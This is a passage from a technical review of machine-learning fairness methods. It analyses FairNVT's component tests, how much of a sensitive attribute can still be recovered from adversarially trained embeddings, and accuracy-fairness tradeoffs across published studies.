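At a weight of 0.3, the network still learns the task, but more slowly. At a weight of 1, it learns nothing from the two uncertain cases and becomes less confident about the two it already classified correctly. The two objectives conflict this sharply because group and label coincide perfectly in the batch. The fairness gradient is largest for people near the cut-off, where a small change can reverse a decision.

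Tang and colleagues varied this weight in their smile detector while keeping the rest of FairNVT in place. The demographic parity gap was 14.5 points at a weight of 0, 14.3 at 0.01, 9.1 at 0.3 and 5.7 at 1. Accuracy at the same weights was 93.2%, 93.0%, 93.1% and 92.1%. A designer who cares only about demographic parity can therefore more than halve the gap by raising this weight alone, with accuracy dropping by about one point.

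The choice of fairness measure still matters. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 1 widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.7 to 3.5 points. If one group actually smiles more often, pushing the rates of positive predictions together eventually means missing more of that group's smiles. Someone who objects to unequal error rates should penalise those instead.

### FairNVT's component tests

Tang and colleagues also switched the fairness loss, the orthogonality loss and the noise on and off. Together, the two versions of their paper report results for all eight combinations on two pairs of attributes. Each row below gives one training run per pair. The figures for smiling come from the final version, and those for big nose come from the April version.

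| Fairness loss | Orthogonality loss | Noise | Smiling, gender: parity gap | Accuracy | Big nose, age: parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 14.1 | 93.1 | 23.7 | 83.2 |
| Off | On | Off | 14.3 | 93.4 | 23.8 | 83.5 |
| Off | Off | On | 14.8 | 93.0 | 23.4 | 83.0 |
| Off | On | On | 14.5 | 93.2 | 24.9 | 83.2 |
| On | Off | Off | 8.6 | 92.7 | 13.1 | 82.4 |
| On | On | Off | 9.3 | 93.0 | 12.7 | 82.6 |
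| On | Off | On | 9.8 | 92.8 | 13.3 | 82.4 |
| On | On | On | 9.1 | 93.1 | 12.6 | 82.2 |

Without the fairness loss, the smile detector's gap stays between 14 and 15 points with or without noise. Averaged over the other settings, the fairness loss cuts the gap by 5.2 points for smiling and 11.0 for big noses, and lowers accuracy by 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively. Noise widens the average gap by half a point or less, and the orthogonality loss changes it by about a tenth of a point or less. In repeated runs of the full method, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 points for smiling and 1.5 for big noses, so single runs are enough to establish the effect of the fairness loss but not the much smaller effects of the other two components. The April version also includes a partial test for smiling, with standard deviations, that supports this pattern. The gap was 13.8 points with all three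 components off, 14.6 with only the fairness loss off, and about 10 with the fairness loss on.

Adding noise did help with error rates. With the fairness loss on, it lowered the equalized odds gap by 1.2 or 1.3 points in all four comparisons. For big noses, the gap fell from 4.6 to 3.3 without the orthogonality loss and from 3.8 to 2.6 with it. These gaps are probably the larger of the two differences in error rates, rather than the usual average of the two. In 11 of the 16 runs, the equalized odds gap equals the equal opportunity gap to the last digit, which would be a strange coincidence for an average.

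The run with only the fairness loss has the smallest smiling gap in the table, 8.6 points. But a different table in the final version gives 14.4 points for what seems to be the same set-up, with a fairness loss and a sensitive branch but no noise or orthogonality loss. Tang and colleagues chose the models differently for the two tables. For the second, they picked the settings with the highest task accuracy, which favours a weak fairness loss. A fairness loss weight of 0.01 would be enough to explain the 14.4 points, since it gave a gap of 14.3 points in the test of weights.

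Selection for accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however, because the model with the 14.4-point gap was less accurate than the single run, at 92.2% against 92.7%. Other settings probably differed too, and they can matter a lot. In the big-nose results, single runs of the full method had parity gaps of 14.8 points with batches of 64 examples, 12.3 with batches of 128 and 22.9 with batches of 256.

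The same uncertainty applies to the earlier finding that a sensitive branch without noise widened the smile detector's parity gap from 11.1 to 14.4 points, and from 22.2 to 27.3 in a second test. The extra sensitive information may be the cause, as Tang and colleagues concluded. But if they chose the settings separately at each step, the larger model may have ended up with a weaker fairness loss.

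The model with an 11.1-point gap is the closest the paper comes to testing a fairness loss without an adversary or a sensitive branch. The gap was 16.9 points for the plain model and 9.9 for the full method, so the fairness loss alone achieved 5.8 of the 7.0 points of improvement. With the fairness loss alone, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 93.1% for the full method, so the other components may help accuracy more than parity.

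A row of results in the April version of the paper casts more doubt on the need for the branch. Tang and colleagues replaced the sensitive embedding with random noise in the task head's input and kept the fairness loss. Accuracy was 93.0% and the parity gap 10.0 points, against 93.1% and 9.9 for the full method. This model had no sensitive branch, so it didn't need a stop-gradient. The full method did better on the equalized odds gap, at 1.5 points against 2.8, and an attacker recovered gender less often from its embedding. The final version omits the row.

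### The block itself remains untested

These tests vary the branch, the noise and the losses, but no two models differ only in whether a stop-gradient keeps the task loss from reaching the sensitive adapters. The tests therefore cannot show whether the stop-gradient helps.

The closest experiments elsewhere do not isolate the effect of a stop-gradient. Lee and colleagues introduced their blocks together with the second encoder and the example weights. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), on melanoma, compared models with and without gradient reversal, which was meant to stop a classifier from relying on traces of the instrument that took the image. Removing the reversal layer from one method lowered its score on four of five test sets, for example from 0.768 to 0.710, and raised it on the fifth from 0.819 to 0.827. For another method, versions with and without reversal each did well on different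 tasks. This comparison does not test a stop-gradient, because removing a reversal layer restores the ordinary gradient unless the programmer also detaches the representation.

The block probably has little effect in FairNVT as published, as the earlier example of a linear head suggested, although this is an inference and not a result. At the noise level of 5 that Tang and colleagues used for smiling, the noise hides the task label as well as S, so reshaping the sensitive branch could do little to reduce the task loss. In the April row with pure noise, discarding the branch altogether barely changed accuracy or parity, which supports the same inference.

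With little or no noise, turning the sensitive branch into a second task branch would reduce an unblocked task loss much more. Tang and colleagues trained a detector with a noise level of 1, which had an accuracy of 93.0% and a parity gap of 9.4 points, but the block was presumably in place, so the run doesn't show what would have happened without it.

The stop-gradient could also matter indirectly. The orthogonality loss pushes the task embedding away from the sensitive embedding, which helps only if the sensitive embedding really represents the sensitive attribute S. Without the stop-gradient, the task loss could change the sensitive embedding so that it represents S less well. The component tests suggest that this would hardly affect the parity gap, since the orthogonality loss itself hardly affected it.

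### Equal rates through unequal treatment

The most serious objection to the fairness loss is that a network can equalise its predictions by recognising each person's group and treating the groups differently. The invented smile detector flagged 58 of 100 women and 35 of 100 men. The least disruptive way to equalise the rates is to drop the 12 flagged women with the lowest scores and add the 11 men who came closest to being flagged, which leaves 46 flagged in each group. To do this, the network has to distinguish women from men. Lipton and colleagues had already proved more generally that, among classifiers that keep the demographic parity gap within a given limit, the most accurate one uses a separate cut-off for each group.

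Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether trained networks do this. They used each of nine CelebA attributes in turn as the task and as S, which gave 72 pairs. For every pair, they trained an image network at each of 12 weightings of a fairness loss, the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict S from its last layer.

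In 71 of the 72 pairs, a heavier fairness loss tended to make S easier to recover, which is the opposite of what an adversary aims for. The trend was statistically significant in 62 pairs. When the task was to predict which faces annotators had called attractive and S was gender, accuracy in recovering gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that treats the groups differently by design. It has a task head f and an ordinary sensitive head g on the same encoder, with no reversal or stop-gradient. After training, they combine the two outputs into one score,

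F = f + a₁ × g + a₂,

and choose the numbers a₁ and a₂ to give high accuracy within a chosen parity gap. Suppose g is 0 for women and 1 for men, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is −0.5. A woman with a task score of 0.4 ends up at −0.1 and gets a negative decision, while a man with −0.3 ends up at 0.2 and gets a positive one. Both heads are linear, so the combination collapses into a single head, and the finished network looks like any other.

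Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ again, this time to copy the decisions of networks trained with the fairness loss. On the attractiveness task, the copies disagreed with the originals about as often as two such networks trained from different random weights disagreed with each other. To test what would happen if the network took a person for a member of the other group, they used the copies and replaced each person's g with the other group's median value. For the networks with the smallest parity gaps, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining from a new random start changed about 7%.

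The 30% figure describes the copies, not the original networks, and comes from a task on which the fairness loss had narrowed a very large gap. On the smiling task, where the gap shrank only from about 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the researchers could not tell whether unequal treatment had occurred. They add that variation between training runs makes it impossible to identify any particular person who suffered from it, and that their findings do not cover every method of enforcing demographic parity.

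Whether this counts against the fairness loss depends on the original objection. If the aim was equal rates, the loss achieves it. But a 1991 amendment to United States employment law forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in job-related tests, even to remedy a disparity. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks like these are therefore likely to be unlawful in many settings, and they call for the law to be changed to permit them. European law is more permissive.

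They also found the fairness loss hard to control. It could halve the parity gap on five of eight CelebA tasks, but could cut it by 80% on only one. If the loss is weighted too heavily, the network can give nearly everyone the same answer. Their two-headed network achieved both reductions on all eight tasks, with one training run per task instead of one for each loss weight.

The reply is much weaker against dependence penalties. If the last layer contains no trace of S, the head cannot apply a different cut-off to each group. Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that learn fair representations, but they do not expect the same result for them. They leave open whether such networks recognise the group in earlier layers. FairNVT is an intermediate case. Its noise hides the sensitive embedding, but the task head still reads a task embedding without noise, and the fairness loss rewards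 any use of S that equalises the rates.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train 12 versions of FairNVT, with and without the stop-gradient, at noise levels of 0, 1 and 5, and with and without the fairness loss. The stop-gradient would need to block gradients from both the task loss and the fairness loss, since otherwise the fairness loss could still reshape the sensitive branch. If the inference about noise is right, the stop-gradient should make a clear difference at a noise level of 0 and almost none at 5.

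Four more versions would test the alternatives with the same frozen transformer and task adapters. Two would have no sensitive branch, one with a fairness loss and one without. The other two would replace the branch with an adversary that reads the task embedding through a gradient reversal layer, again with and without the fairness loss. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing an unmodified model, an equalized odds penalty, gradient reversal, and the two together. It holds the reversal coefficient at zero for the first five passes through the data. This warm-up would also suit the adversary here.

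All 16 versions need the same tuning budget and the same rule for choosing settings. Choosing by accuracy alone would repeat the problem with the 8.6- and 14.4-point results. It would be better to choose the setting with the smallest parity gap among those within one point of the best validation accuracy. Researchers should also report results for several weights on the fairness loss, so that readers can compare versions at equal accuracy.

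Two other results are worth recording besides the parity gap, because the block could affect them without changing the gap. Training an attacker on the task embedding alone would show whether the block helps to keep S out of it. Repeating Lohaus and colleagues' substitution would show how many decisions depend on the group.

Five random starts per version would make a one-point difference easy to detect for smiling, where the parity gap varies between runs by about half a point at most. For big noses, where the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the same precision would take about 45 starts per version. At roughly three hours a run, the smiling experiment would take about a month on one A100, with 240 hours for the final runs and 480 hours to try ten settings for each version.

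## How much of the attribute can still be recovered

When researchers freeze an adversarially trained encoder and train a new attacker on its output, the attacker usually recovers part of S, even though the original adversary often predicts S no better than chance by the end of training. The adversary's chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded S. FairNVT has no adversary, but its leakage figures have a similar weakness, because its main attacker scored near chance on a vector from which a better attacker could have recovered more.

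### Why an adversary at chance proves little

An adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, so its accuracy can understate how much of the attribute a new attacker could recover. In the earlier toy game, the encoder places group 1 at x and group 0 at −x. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the groups overlap, and the adversary guesses group 1 whenever the noisy value is positive. At x = 0.3, this rule is right 62% of the time. The encoder responds by pushing x past zero, and at x = −0.3 the same rule is right only 38% of the time, until the adversary learns to reverse it. The adversary's accuracy averages 50% across these two values of x. A new attacker would reach 62% at either value, because it trains on a frozen encoder and has time to learn which side each group is on.

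The adversary is also only one classifier, with one architecture and one set of starting weights. The encoder can defeat it by encoding S in a pattern the adversary doesn't currently detect. Someone who later wants to recover S can try many classifiers and keep the best.

*TEMPER* contains a recent example from face recognition. In one variant of the method, the training classifier received face templates with random noise added, but the system stored them without the noise. The classifier's balanced accuracy on gender was at most 51.8% at all four strengths of the privacy loss, but new attackers scored at least 62.2% on the stored templates.

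### Elazar and Goldberg's tweets

The founding result on this problem comes from Elazar and Goldberg, who used two collections of tweets. In one, a statistical model had estimated each author's race from location and wording. The other covered 436 users, and annotators had worked out their gender and age mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Elazar and Goldberg trained on about 160,000 tweets from each collection and tested on 10,000.

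The encoder was a recurrent network with one of two tasks. One was to predict whether the emojis the researchers had deleted from a tweet were positive or negative. The other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. Random guessing would be right half the time on every label.

| Task | S | Attacker, no adversary used | Adversary during training | Attacker after adversarial training |
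|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy in the first row was actually 49.0%. The table counts this as 51.0%, because reversing every guess would give that score.

Adversarial training removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over chance in the first row, but only 16% for gender. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture and used the same tweets, so the gap between their results cannot be due to a more powerful attacker.

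The attacker for race was even more accurate, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets that were not used in adversarial training. Attackers trained on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets predicted S for the other 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalise to new tweets.

Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, changed the reversal strength λ, and trained several adversaries at once from different starting weights. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best version of the first two changes, so it slightly overstates how well they work.

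| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other value of λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No version reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%, and no single change worked best for all three attributes. Stronger adversarial training was also less stable. With five adversaries, the encoder learned nothing about the task for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task.

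Race was easier to recover when it was correlated with sentiment in the training data, as sensitive attributes often are with task labels in practice. In that setting, the attacker identified race 73.5% of the time without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard adversary and 58.6% with five adversaries. The attacker did better against larger adversaries than against the standard one, with accuracies between 63.8% and 69.4%.

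Rare words may explain part of the remaining leakage. Elazar and Goldberg compared tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly with tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The first group contained rarer words. A rare word appears only a few times during training, so the encoder has little chance to unlearn the word's association with a group.

### Later tests on images, medical text and faces

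In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found the same partial removal in photographs. They trained networks to list the objects in everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and to name the activity in pictures from the imSitu dataset. They then used attacker models to predict from each network's output scores whether the person in a picture was a man or a woman, using equal numbers of pictures of each.

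An adversary on the last convolutional layer, just before the classifier, cut the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 70.5% to 64.9% on COCO and from 76.9% to 62.7% on imSitu. Some of the remaining leakage comes from the task itself. Plates, for example, appear more often with women in COCO, so even a correct list of objects is a clue to gender. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the network's predictions. Attackers using these labels were right 60.4% of the time on COCO and 56.0% on imSitu. The networks trained with an adversary still leaked 4.6 and 6.6 points more than labels of the same accuracy.

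These scores are for the networks' outputs, not the layer the adversary took as input. Each network computes its outputs from that layer, so the best attacker on the layer could do at least as well at recovering the attribute.

Removing S from one vector does not remove it from others in the same model. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests a language model that writes summaries, where S is gender from electronic health records. An adversary made gender harder to recover from the vector for the last token (the final word or piece of a word in the text), but recovery stayed well above the chance level of 0.50. On the vector averaged over all tokens, the attacker scored between 0.995 and 0.997.

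A simple attacker is often enough to recover information about a sensitive attribute. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes after adversarial training.

The strongest evidence for adversaries comes from the main method in *TEMPER*, which trains a linear map of face embeddings to make a classifier as uncertain as possible about gender. *TEMPER* also trains the classifier on templates from earlier in training, so the map cannot easily leave gender in a pattern that the classifier no longer detects. The best of four kinds of attacker predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 52.5%, while the system recognised 82.4% of matching pairs at a low rate of false matches. The best earlier method recognised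 76.7% at the same leakage. This advantage came largely from how the map was initialised and from a term that preserved similarities between pictures of the same person, so it can't be credited to the adversary alone.

In the same tests, a much simpler method beat PASS, an older adversarial method that trains against several classifiers. The simpler method keeps only the main directions of variation in the embeddings and uses no gender labels. Wherever PASS's gender leakage was between 54.6% and 91.0%, the simpler method recognised faces at least as well with no more leakage. Researchers can therefore see an adversary's benefit clearly only by comparing it with ordinary compression.

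### FairNVT's near-chance score

In the final version of the FairNVT paper, Tang and colleagues trained attackers to predict gender from four of the model's vectors. Always guessing the larger group would be right 57% of the time.

| Vector | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task embedding | 68.3% |
| Sensitive embedding before noise | 99.0% |
| Sensitive embedding after noise | 51.7% |
| Fused embedding | 52.1% |

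The paper's text gives an accuracy of about 80% for recovering gender from the task embedding, but the table gives 68.3%. With either figure, the 52.1% for the fused embedding in the last row does not show that gender is hidden. The fused embedding contains the task embedding, so an attacker could ignore the noised half, predict gender from the task embedding alone, and be right at least 68.3% of the time. The 52.1% therefore understates the leakage.

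The attacker on the fused embedding also did worse than always guessing the larger group. The same was true when age was the sensitive attribute: the attacker scored 67.6%, while the larger group made up 77% of the images. Deeper attackers did little better, with an accuracy on gender of 52.2% for three hidden layers and 52.4% for ten.

The size of the noise probably explains the failure. Tang and colleagues varied the clipping limit C and the noise level σ. The noise on each coordinate is σ × C, but the limit given earlier on an attacker's balanced accuracy from the noised half depends only on σ. The table below combines their tests, assuming that C was 10 when they varied σ alone.

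| C | σ | Noise per coordinate | Upper limit from the noised half | Attacker on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 58% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 84% | 67.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 51% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 58% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 98% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 58% | 53.1% |

The attackers' scores fell from 89.0% to about 52% as the size of the noise rose from 5 to 50. If the attackers had been recovering gender from the noised half, their scores should have followed the upper limit instead. Most likely, the task embedding reveals gender, and large noise in the other half stops the attacker from learning to recover it.

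The first row is the strongest evidence for this. With σ = 5, the noised half can add at most 8 points to the accuracy of the best attacker on the task embedding. An attacker reached 89.0%, so an attacker using the task embedding alone must have been able to reach about 81%. This figure comes from a separate training run, but it is closer to the 80% in the paper's text than to the 68.3% in its table.

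The attacker's design makes the explanation plausible. It has the same architecture as the task head, whose first layer computes weighted sums of all 1,536 inputs and passes each sum through a tanh function. With the usual starting weights in PyTorch, which Tang and colleagues used, noise of 50 in half of the inputs produces sums of around 20. The tanh function is nearly flat for sums beyond about 3 in either direction, so almost no gradient passes through it and the attacker learns very slowly. The task head can detect smiles from the same vector, but it trains together with the task adapters, which can make the signal for smiling larger, while the attacker has to use the vector as it is.

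Rescaling every input to the same spread would probably fix much of this. Attackers in *TEMPER* also had to be trained carefully. One deep network, trained without rescaling its inputs or weighting the groups equally, assigned every test face to the larger gender group.

### Averaging away the noise

FairNVT draws fresh noise each time, so someone who can submit the same photograph repeatedly can average the results and partly cancel out the noise.

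The main smile detector used C = 10 and σ = 5. In the paper's tests of clipping and noise, the rows with these values match the full method's accuracy and all three fairness gaps. With these settings, two groups lie at most 20 apart under noise of 50 per coordinate, so the earlier limit, Φ(1/σ), is 58% for a single draw. Averaging n draws divides the noise by √n, which gives

best accuracy = Φ(0.2 × √n).

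| Draws averaged | Noise per coordinate | Best accuracy from the noised half | Reported attacker on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58% | 52.1% |
| 5 | 22 | 67% | 63.6% |
| 50 | 7 | 92% | 92.5% |

The reported scores are close to the calculated limits for five and fifty draws. The fifty-draw score is slightly above its limit, which is possible because the fused embedding also contains the task embedding. The match does not prove that the attacker recovered gender from the noised half, because averaging fifty draws also reduces the noise to about 7 per coordinate. In the earlier tests, attackers did well at that noise level even when they could learn little from the noised half.

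Either way, the protection fails when an attacker can collect many draws. By the formula, if the two groups are as far apart as clipping allows, about 135 draws would be enough to recover the attribute with 99% accuracy from the noised half alone. A designer could store one noised vector per photograph and return it every time, but an attacker could still average over different photographs of the same person. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, which would raise the limit on the attacker's accuracy to 81%.

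### What each method can promise

Gradient reversal changes the encoder. If it removes some information about S from the embedding, someone who receives only the embedding cannot recover that information by averaging or discarding coordinates. But the method does not guarantee how much information it removes, since a new attacker may recover more about S than previous attackers did.

A branch behind a stop-gradient is meant to keep S. An attacker predicted S correctly 99.0% of the time from FairNVT's clean sensitive embedding, compared with 98.7% from the plain model's embedding. Protection therefore has to come from how the branch's output is processed afterwards. Adding noise limits how much of S any attacker can recover, but the limit covers only the noised half of the fused embedding and weakens with each further draw of noise. It also assumes that the attacker cannot run the sensitive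 adapters and read their output before the noise is added.

Even if the branch's output is deleted before the embedding is shared, an attacker can still predict gender correctly from the remaining half, the task embedding, at least 68.3% of the time. The stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, so only the penalties work to remove S from it. FairNVT removed most of the plain model's leakage from the task embedding without an adversary if the true figure is close to 68.3%, but much less if it is 80% or more.

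### A sound leakage test

Researchers should train the attacker on different people from those used to train the encoder, and test it on a third group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for both faces and chest X-rays. It keeps all images of one person in the same set, because otherwise the attacker could recognise someone it had already seen and recall that person's attribute.

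The test should include nonlinear attackers. LEACE, a formula that edits embeddings so that the groups have equal averages, prevents linear classifiers from predicting S on the data used to fit the formula. In *TEMPER*, LEACE reduced a linear attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network scored 95.8% before LEACE and 96.0% after. Researchers should rescale the inputs, give both groups equal weight in training, and report the highest score from several kinds of attacker. Because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a slight overestimate, *TEMPER* counts anything up to 52.5% as near chance for gender.

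Attackers should also try to predict S among people with the same task label. An embedding that is useful for the task may reveal S simply because S and the label are related, and a test on everyone together can't separate this from additional leakage. He et al. show the difference with 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and S is whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

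An attacker's score is the probability that it ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5, and the diagnosis alone gives 0.89. After LEACE, attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, so the embeddings held information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, even though an attacker using them scored below 0.89 across all patients.

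The one-bit representation from the first section has the same problem. It revealed nothing about gender on its own, but among smiling people a 0 always meant a woman. He and colleagues prove that when S and the task label are related, a representation that is independent of S overall but still helps to predict the label must reveal something about S among people who share a label. Researchers therefore need to state which kind of leakage they are trying to remove, and an attacker should receive the task label whenever a real recipient might have it.

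Evaluators should run attackers on every vector that leaves the system and, if the vectors contain noise, on as many draws as a recipient could collect. They should also check that each attacker works. It should succeed on an embedding known to contain S, and an attacker on a combined vector should do at least as well as one on any of its parts. FairNVT's main attacker fails the second check. Retraining it on rescaled inputs would take little work, since the encoder is already trained, and would help settle whether the fused embedding leaks closer to 68% or 80%.

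## Whether hiding the attribute makes predictions fairer, and what it costs in accuracy

An encoder could pass all of these leakage tests and still lead to unfair or inaccurate predictions. A representation with no information about S guarantees demographic parity, by the total variation bound, but this reduces accuracy when the task label is positive more often in one group than in the other. In practice, training usually removes only some of the information about S, and only experiments can show whether partial removal makes predictions fairer.

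### A lower bound on error

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Zhao and Gordon prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor has no demographic parity gap, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |P(Y = 1 | S = 0) − P(Y = 1 | S = 1)|.

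Suppose the base rates are 30% and 50%.

1. With no parity gap, the predictor gives a positive prediction to the same share r of each group.
2. If it were right about everyone in group 0, it would label 30% of them positive. Each mistake changes the number of positive predictions by one, so reaching r takes an error rate of at least |r − 0.30|.
3. In group 1, reaching r takes an error rate of at least |r − 0.50|.
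4. The distances from r to 0.30 and to 0.50 add up to at least 0.20, so the two error rates do too.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more. If r is 40%, both groups could have error rates of 10%. If r is 30%, group 0 could have no errors, but group 1 would have an error rate of at least 20%. If group 1 were only a tenth of the population, the overall error rate could then be as low as 2%. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when a minority group has a high error rate.

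Allowing a parity gap lowers the bound by the size of the gap. With a gap of 10 points, the two error rates in the example must add up to at least 10%. The bound applies to every training method, but only to demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. It also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents accuracy parity as an alternative because a perfect predictor can satisfy it.

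Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had high incomes. The table gives their results in percentages and percentage points. The lower bound is calculated from the base rates and the parity gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Lower bound on the sum | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 18.9 |
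| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 0.7 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 16.9 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The lower bound rose by almost 16 points, but the actual sum rose by only 2, because the ordinary network already made far more mistakes than the bound required. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

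Zhao and Gordon also prove that similar representations bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule suits both groups. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only slightly, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the adversary's highest weight.

### Leakage and fairness in text classification

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared eight ways of training text classifiers on two datasets. In the first, Moji, the task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the sensitive attribute S is whether the tweet's author writes African American English or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the tweets are either happy and in African American English or sad and in Standard American English. The test data contain equal numbers of all four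 combinations of mood and dialect. In the second dataset, BIOS, the task is to predict occupation, and S is gender.

Four of the methods are designed to hide S. INLP repeatedly removes the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict S. Another method trains three adversaries and encourages them to detect different patterns. Two contrastive methods mix the groups' representations, one across the whole dataset and the other within each task label. FairBatch and EOGLB leave the representation alone and change how much each example counts in training, to narrow the gap in predictions between groups. Gate gives the model S as an input and trains it on balanced data.

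The fairness measure is the root mean square of the equal opportunity gaps for all task labels. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Moji: attacker | Gap | Accuracy | BIOS: attacker | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 38.8 | 72.3 | 98.0 | 14.9 | 82.3 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 14.4 | 73.3 | 97.6 | 11.4 | 82.3 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 75.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 | 81.9 |
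| Contrastive, whole dataset | 54.2 | 11.9 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 15.7 | 82.1 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 80.1 | 15.9 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 14.8 | 81.8 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 9.4 | 75.1 | 98.0 | 10.5 | 82.2 |
| EOGLB | 85.7 | 9.9 | 75.2 | 97.2 | 11.6 | 81.7 |
| Gate | 100.0 | 9.9 | 76.2 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 83.7 |

Gate's results show that a model can have a small equal opportunity gap without hiding S at all. On BIOS, the contrastive method that hid gender best had a slightly larger gap than ordinary training. The attacker still predicted gender correctly 76% of the time with this method, so the result is evidence only about partial hiding.

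Shen and colleagues also found that the correlation between hiding S and making fair predictions was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on BIOS. To calculate this, they sorted the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs, and drew 20,000 points per family. Drawing more points does not add methods, so the correlations depend heavily on which eight methods they chose, and the individual rows are more informative.

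Accuracy on Moji rose with every method, probably because the test data has no link between dialect and sentiment. A model that relies less on dialect makes fewer mistakes there. On BIOS, only Gate improved accuracy.

### Image studies from 2022 and 2024

In two earlier comparisons on images, adversarial training had mixed results in the first and poor results in the second. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested gradient reversal on nine combinations of task and sensitive attributes in CelebA. Gradient reversal narrowed the equalized odds gap in all nine. On average, it reduced the gap by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.9 points.

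Park and colleagues also added gradient reversal to two contrastive methods, SupCon and their own FSCL+. The task was to predict attractiveness, with gender as S. SupCon gives images with the same task label similar representations and pushes images with different labels apart. If most of the faces labelled attractive are women, gender helps to separate the labels, so the encoder learns it. FSCL+ compares each face only with differently labelled faces of the same gender, so gender no longer helps. It also gives each combination of label and gender equal weight.

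| Method | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 30.5 | 80.5 |
| SupCon with gradient reversal | 21.0 | 76.6 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1 |
| FSCL+ with gradient reversal | 9.0 | 79.2 |

Gradient reversal made SupCon fairer but less accurate, and made FSCL+ less fair. The 2.5-point increase in unfairness for FSCL+ is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations were about half a point over three runs. FSCL+ may already have removed most of the gender information that affected predictions, leaving the adversary with little useful gradient to pass back.

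Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, compared 13 methods on CelebA, UTKFace and CIFAR-10S, a set of small object pictures in which the sensitive attribute S is whether the picture is in colour. Among the six methods that change the training process, adversarial training had the lowest accuracy on every dataset and the largest equalized odds gap in all four tests. Its gap ranged from 16 to 56 points, while the smallest gap in each test ranged from 0.6 to 16 points. The adversarial method used a confusion loss like *FairDisCo*'s, so these results are not a test of gradient reversal.

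Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results: other features can stand in for S, and S is connected to features that the task needs, so removing it loses useful information. The second reason fits the low accuracy, but the first is less convincing because an adversary that reads the representation can detect such stand-ins and push the encoder to remove them. A weak adversary would miss some, but the study did not measure leakage. Its fairness table also has no results for an ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training was better or worse than doing nothing.

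### When hiding S can only cost accuracy

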